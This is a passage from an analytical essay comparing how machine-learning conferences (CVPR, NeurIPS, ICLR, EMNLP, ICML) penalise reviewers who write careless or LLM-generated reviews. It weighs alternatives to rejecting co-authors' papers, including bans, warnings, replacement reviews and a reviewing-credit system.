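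ICLR's 2026 rules were more permissive about LLMs but included similar penalties. Reviewers could use LLMs for writing if they disclosed it. Area chairs were to warn anyone who wrote a poor review, and reviewers who ignored the warning could have their own papers rejected. Under its separate LLM policy, ICLR could reject all submissions from a reviewer who broke confidentiality by giving a paper to an LLM.

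ICLR seems to have carried out little of this. In November 2025, it announced that it was taking "punitive measures" and would report on irresponsible reviewers. In its March 2026 retrospective, it said it had run two AI detectors on every review and told area chairs which reviews both had classified as entirely AI-generated. Area chairs considered this when judging a review's quality, and ICLR would remove reviewers who repeatedly submitted low-quality reviews from its future pool. It reported 779 desk rejections in total but attributed none to poor reviewing.

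The organisers said they showed restraint because detectors are unreliable and because they did not want to penalise someone whose judgements were sound but who had used an LLM to help with the writing. ICML's random phrases solved the detection problem, but ICML still risked penalising such reviewers.

### Longer penalties in language research

Natural language processing conferences share a reviewing system called ACL Rolling Review, which runs in cycles through the year. Its *Changes to reviewer volunteering requirement and incentives in May 2025 cycle* describes CVPR's compulsory reviewing as a successful experiment. It also mentions CVPR's 19 rejections and the similar penalty that NeurIPS had just announced.

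EMNLP, one of the conferences that use the system, imposed its own penalty in 2025. It rejected a paper, and barred it from the next cycle, if at least one author met all of the conference's criteria for a severe violation. In their decision email, the program chairs said they had rejected 82 papers for this reason, about 1 per cent of 8,174 submissions. The ban added to the co-authors' loss, because they had to wait or take the paper outside the system. ICML did not impose this delay.

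By the end of 2025, ACL Rolling Review had also announced that unresponsive reviewers would lose access to the reviews of their own papers and might be barred from a later cycle (*Announcement for authors and reviewers submitting to January ARR*, 2025).

### The rules side by side

| Conference | What could cost a reviewer a paper | Who decided | Which papers were at risk | Papers known to be rejected |
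|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVPR 2025 | Missing or highly irresponsible reviews | Program chairs, after area chairs flagged a review | All the reviewer's papers | 19, counting only those CVPR would have accepted |
| NeurIPS 2025 | Gross negligence that continued after a warning | Program chairs, after area chairs flagged a review | All the reviewer's papers | 11 |
| EMNLP 2025 | Meeting all the criteria for a severe violation | Program chairs | The reviewer's papers, also barred from the next cycle | 82 |
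| ICLR 2026 | Ignoring a warning about a poor review, hiding LLM use, or breaking confidentiality | Organisers, after area chairs flagged a review | All the reviewer's papers | Unknown |
| CVPR 2026 | Late or highly irresponsible reviews, including those with substantial LLM help | Program chairs | All the reviewer's papers | Unknown |
| ICML 2026 | One flagged review under Policy A | Organisers, after a search and a human check | Papers that nominated the reviewer | 497 |

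KDD is missing from the table because little is known about how it applies its rule, including how many papers it has rejected. Song and colleagues list it among the conferences with a similar rejection policy for 2026.

A CVPR reviewer with ten papers could lose all ten, while an ICML reviewer could lose at most two. ICML still rejected far more papers, because its method could prove hundreds of violations and it treated a single violation as enough for rejection. The other conferences relied on area chairs to notice bad reviews, which limited how many people they could penalise.

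These precedents weaken any complaint that ICML's penalty was unexpected. They are weaker evidence that it was fair, because the organisers largely copied one another. NeurIPS followed CVPR, ACL Rolling Review cited both when it changed its own rules, and ICLR took its rule on withholding reviews from NeurIPS. The fact that several conferences have the same rule therefore doesn't show that each independently judged that innocent co-authors should bear the loss.

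ICLR has kept the penalty for 2027. Under its *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews*, anyone who uses an LLM on a review must also submit the original assessment they wrote themselves and their exchanges with the LLM. If the final review differs substantially from the original, ICLR treats this as misrepresentation and may reject all the reviewer's papers or restrict their future submissions. The second option would let ICLR punish Ben without rejecting the paper he has just written with Chen.

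### Banning the reviewer

ICML could have let Ben and Chen's paper continue and barred Ben from submitting to the 2027 conference. This would have spared everyone on his current papers. The same ban would also have penalized the 108 flagged reviewers who lost nothing in March because they were not the nominated reviewer for any active submission.

Banning a senior researcher, however, could hurt more innocent people than ICML's rule did. Suppose a professor co-authors ten papers a year with her students. Under the March rule, ICML could reject two of them, while a one-year ban would keep out all ten. Her students would at least know about the ban in advance and could submit elsewhere. Limiting how many papers she could submit, instead of banning her completely, would reduce the damage.

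A ban should deter people who expect to submit every year, but Ben could avoid much of its effect by sending his papers to NeurIPS or ICLR. To prevent this, conferences would have to share names and enforce one another's bans. They have begun to share information, and CVPR planned to give other conferences' program chairs data on each reviewer's performance. A shared ban would need better safeguards than a private exchange of data, including an appeal process and an expiry date. Organisers would have to keep records of bans for years, but this would take less work than replacing discarded reviews.

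Banning Ben only from reviewing would protect other authors from him, but would also excuse him from work he may not have wanted. It would be a real penalty if he could no longer serve as the reciprocal reviewer for his own papers. Ben would then need a co-author willing to review in his place, and Chen would know this before agreeing to write with him. But ICML exempts papers that have no author qualified to review. Unless it changed that rule, Ben could submit his solo papers without owing any reviews.

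A more serious weakness is that a ban would not worry some reviewers, such as a co-author who is about to leave research for a job in industry. If a team nominated that person, the others would have no reason to care how well that person reviewed. A team might even add a stranger to the paper for this purpose. ICLR acknowledges that its 2027 limits on papers without a qualified reviewer create an incentive for researchers to offer "gift authorships" on work they did not contribute to.

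ICML's rule is better protected against this trick because the team's own paper depends on the person it nominates. That is a good practical reason to penalize the paper as well as the reviewer, but the penalty need not be immediate rejection.

### A warning for the first flagged review

If ICML had only issued a warning to everyone with a single flagged review, at least 217 of the 506 flagged reviewers would have avoided a harsher penalty. This would have protected their co-authors and reviewers who had made an honest mistake about which policy applied. It would have been almost no extra work for the organisers, who had to write to these people anyway.

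A reviewer warned about a careless review at NeurIPS or ICLR can improve it, but a warning can't undo giving a paper to a chatbot. ICML also found the flags only after reviews were in, so a reviewer who used an LLM for all six of their reviews would have received their first warning after submitting them all. A warning would therefore have to cover one flagged review, rather than every violation found the first time a reviewer was caught.

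Such a rule would let every reviewer use a chatbot once and receive only a warning, perhaps once at each conference. ICML could make the warning more unpleasant by recording it, telling the co-authors, and treating any later violation as a second offence. Nagin's research suggests that a mild consequence can deter people if they expect to face it, but nobody has tested whether an embarrassing email would be enough to deter reviewers.

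ICML could also have adapted the withholding penalty by refusing to release the reviews of Ben and Chen's paper until Ben replaced his flagged review with one he wrote himself. Chen would still have suffered for Ben's conduct, but would have lost a few days instead of the paper. The main difficulty is that Ben could have paraphrased the AI-written review, and the hidden phrases would probably not have revealed this. The authors he had wronged might also have preferred not to get another review from him.

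### Rejecting only the reviewer's lead-author papers

In machine learning, the first author has usually done most of the work, and the last is often the supervisor. If ICML had rejected papers only when the flagged reviewer was the first author, it would not have rejected a student's paper because their professor broke the rule. Rejections of that kind were the least defensible in March, and the organisers could have avoided them with very little extra work because they already had the author lists.

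But it would also have let many senior researchers off. Zhong gives figures for ICLR 2025 that show how differently papers are distributed:

| Authors ranked by number of submissions | As first author | As last author | In any position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 7 | 34 | 42 |
| 100th | 3 | 8 | 14 |

Each column ranks authors separately, so the same person might not appear in all three. But a supervisor could be the last author on 34 papers and the first author on none. Under a lead-author rule, they could use a chatbot for every review without risking any submission, while a student who did it once could lose their only paper.

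The rule would also be easy to get around. Teams could nominate a reviewer from the middle of the author list, or move a careless reviewer out of first place. NeurIPS lets authors change their order even after the abstract deadline, and ICLR 2027 allows it until the full paper is due. A conference could fix the order before assigning reviewers, but it would still have to decide how to treat papers with joint first authors. And if the violator was the lead author, the co-authors would still lose the paper, as they did at ICML.

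### Letting the co-authors do the missing work

The best alternative available in March was probably to let the other authors save the paper by supplying replacement reviews. This would fit the strongest defence of ICML's rule, that the authors owed the conference reviewing and had not provided it. It would also give them a reason to nominate someone reliable, since they would have to do the work if that person failed.

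The workload would have been reasonable. If each of the 497 teams had supplied two reviews, ICML would have received 994, slightly more than the 900 or so it deleted. The timing would have been harder, since ICML announced the rejections only six days before authors were due to start replying. CVPR's 2026 calendar set aside ten days for emergency reviews, which suggests that replacements are possible if organisers identify the gaps quickly. Area chairs would still have had to check each new reviewer's conflicts of interest and knowledge of the subject.

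Some teams had only one qualified author, so they could not have accepted the offer. A student whose professor was the only qualified reviewer would have needed another option, such as finding an outside volunteer or having the professor do extra reviews the following year.

By itself, this would deter Ben only if he cared about making extra work for Chen. A professor might also pass the work on to a student. ICML would therefore have needed a separate penalty for Ben, such as limiting his submissions in 2027. Replacement reviewers could also have used chatbots, especially with a few days' notice, but they would have known that ICML was checking and that their own paper could be rejected.

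### Reviewing for credits

Zhong wants conferences to stop relying on a single drastic penalty. Under his system, researchers would earn "OpenReview Points" for useful work, spend them on privileges, and lose them for bad reviewing. He made up the following values to illustrate the idea:

| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Complete an ordinary review | Earn 1 |
| Complete an emergency review | Earn 2 |
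| Be recognised as an outstanding reviewer | Earn 3 more |
| Opt out of an assigned review duty | Spend 5 |
| Excuse a co-author from reciprocal reviewing | Spend 10 |
| Submit a paper | Deposit 10, returned if the paper is a fair attempt |
| Request an additional expert reviewer | Spend 50 |
| Receive free conference registration | Spend 100 |

A conference using this system could take points from Ben for the flagged review without penalizing his paper with Chen. Ben would then find it harder to submit papers or to avoid reviewing in future. Chen might still have to make up for the points Ben lost, because Zhong would let co-authors pool their points. But if conferences made balances visible, Chen could check Ben's before starting another project with him.

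The system could also prevent some violations. Zhong calls compulsory reviewing "a slow-acting poison" because it recruits people who lack the time or expertise to do it well. An overworked reviewer could spend five points to be excused, and the conference could offer points to attract someone more willing. ACL Rolling Review took a small step toward this in July 2025, when it began considering requests from qualified authors to be excused if they lack the relevant expertise.

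Small penalties would let conferences act on the vague or careless reviews that they now mostly ignore. If authors reported a review, the reviewer would be penalized only if the paper's other reviewers voted almost unanimously that the review was unacceptable and the area chair confirmed this. The reviewer could then appeal. Reviewers could still use the vote against a colleague who disagreed with them.

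He proposes four defences against people who try to game the system:

- restricting some charges and privileges to a paper's lead authors,
- limiting how often someone can earn or spend points in a particular way,
- raising the price each time someone uses the same privilege, and
- letting other reviewers and the area chair vote on penalties and awards.

He would also forbid people to sell points or give them away, because a rich laboratory could otherwise buy its way out of reviewing. A group might still try to collect points through one person and add that person to many papers, but that person could not buy privileges reserved for lead authors, and repeated purchases would take many points.

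These defences do not solve the problem of people who would not care about a low balance, such as someone leaving research. Zhong would also give newcomers some free points and a period of lighter penalties, which would help beginners but tempt people with bad records to return under a new name. This worry is realistic, since NeurIPS was already dealing with fake reviewer accounts in 2025.

The requirements for earning rewards would need work too. Someone who wrote six ordinary reviews at every conference would need 17 conferences to earn free registration, which ICML gave to the top quarter of its reviewers in a single year. Zhong recommends first working out how many rewards a conference can afford, then setting the requirements to match.

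Credits would take the organisers more work than any of the other alternatives. They would have to record points, judge complaints, hear appeals and, for the full system, agree on rules with other conferences. Zhong acknowledges that ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR rarely coordinate in this way. He suggests that ACL Rolling Review is better placed to begin, because its conferences already share penalties. He also suggests that a conference acting alone could start by using points to allocate the free registrations it already gives away. ICML could not have built such a system in the six days between the review deadline and the rejections, but even without one it could have limited Ben's future submissions and asked his co-authors for replacement reviews.
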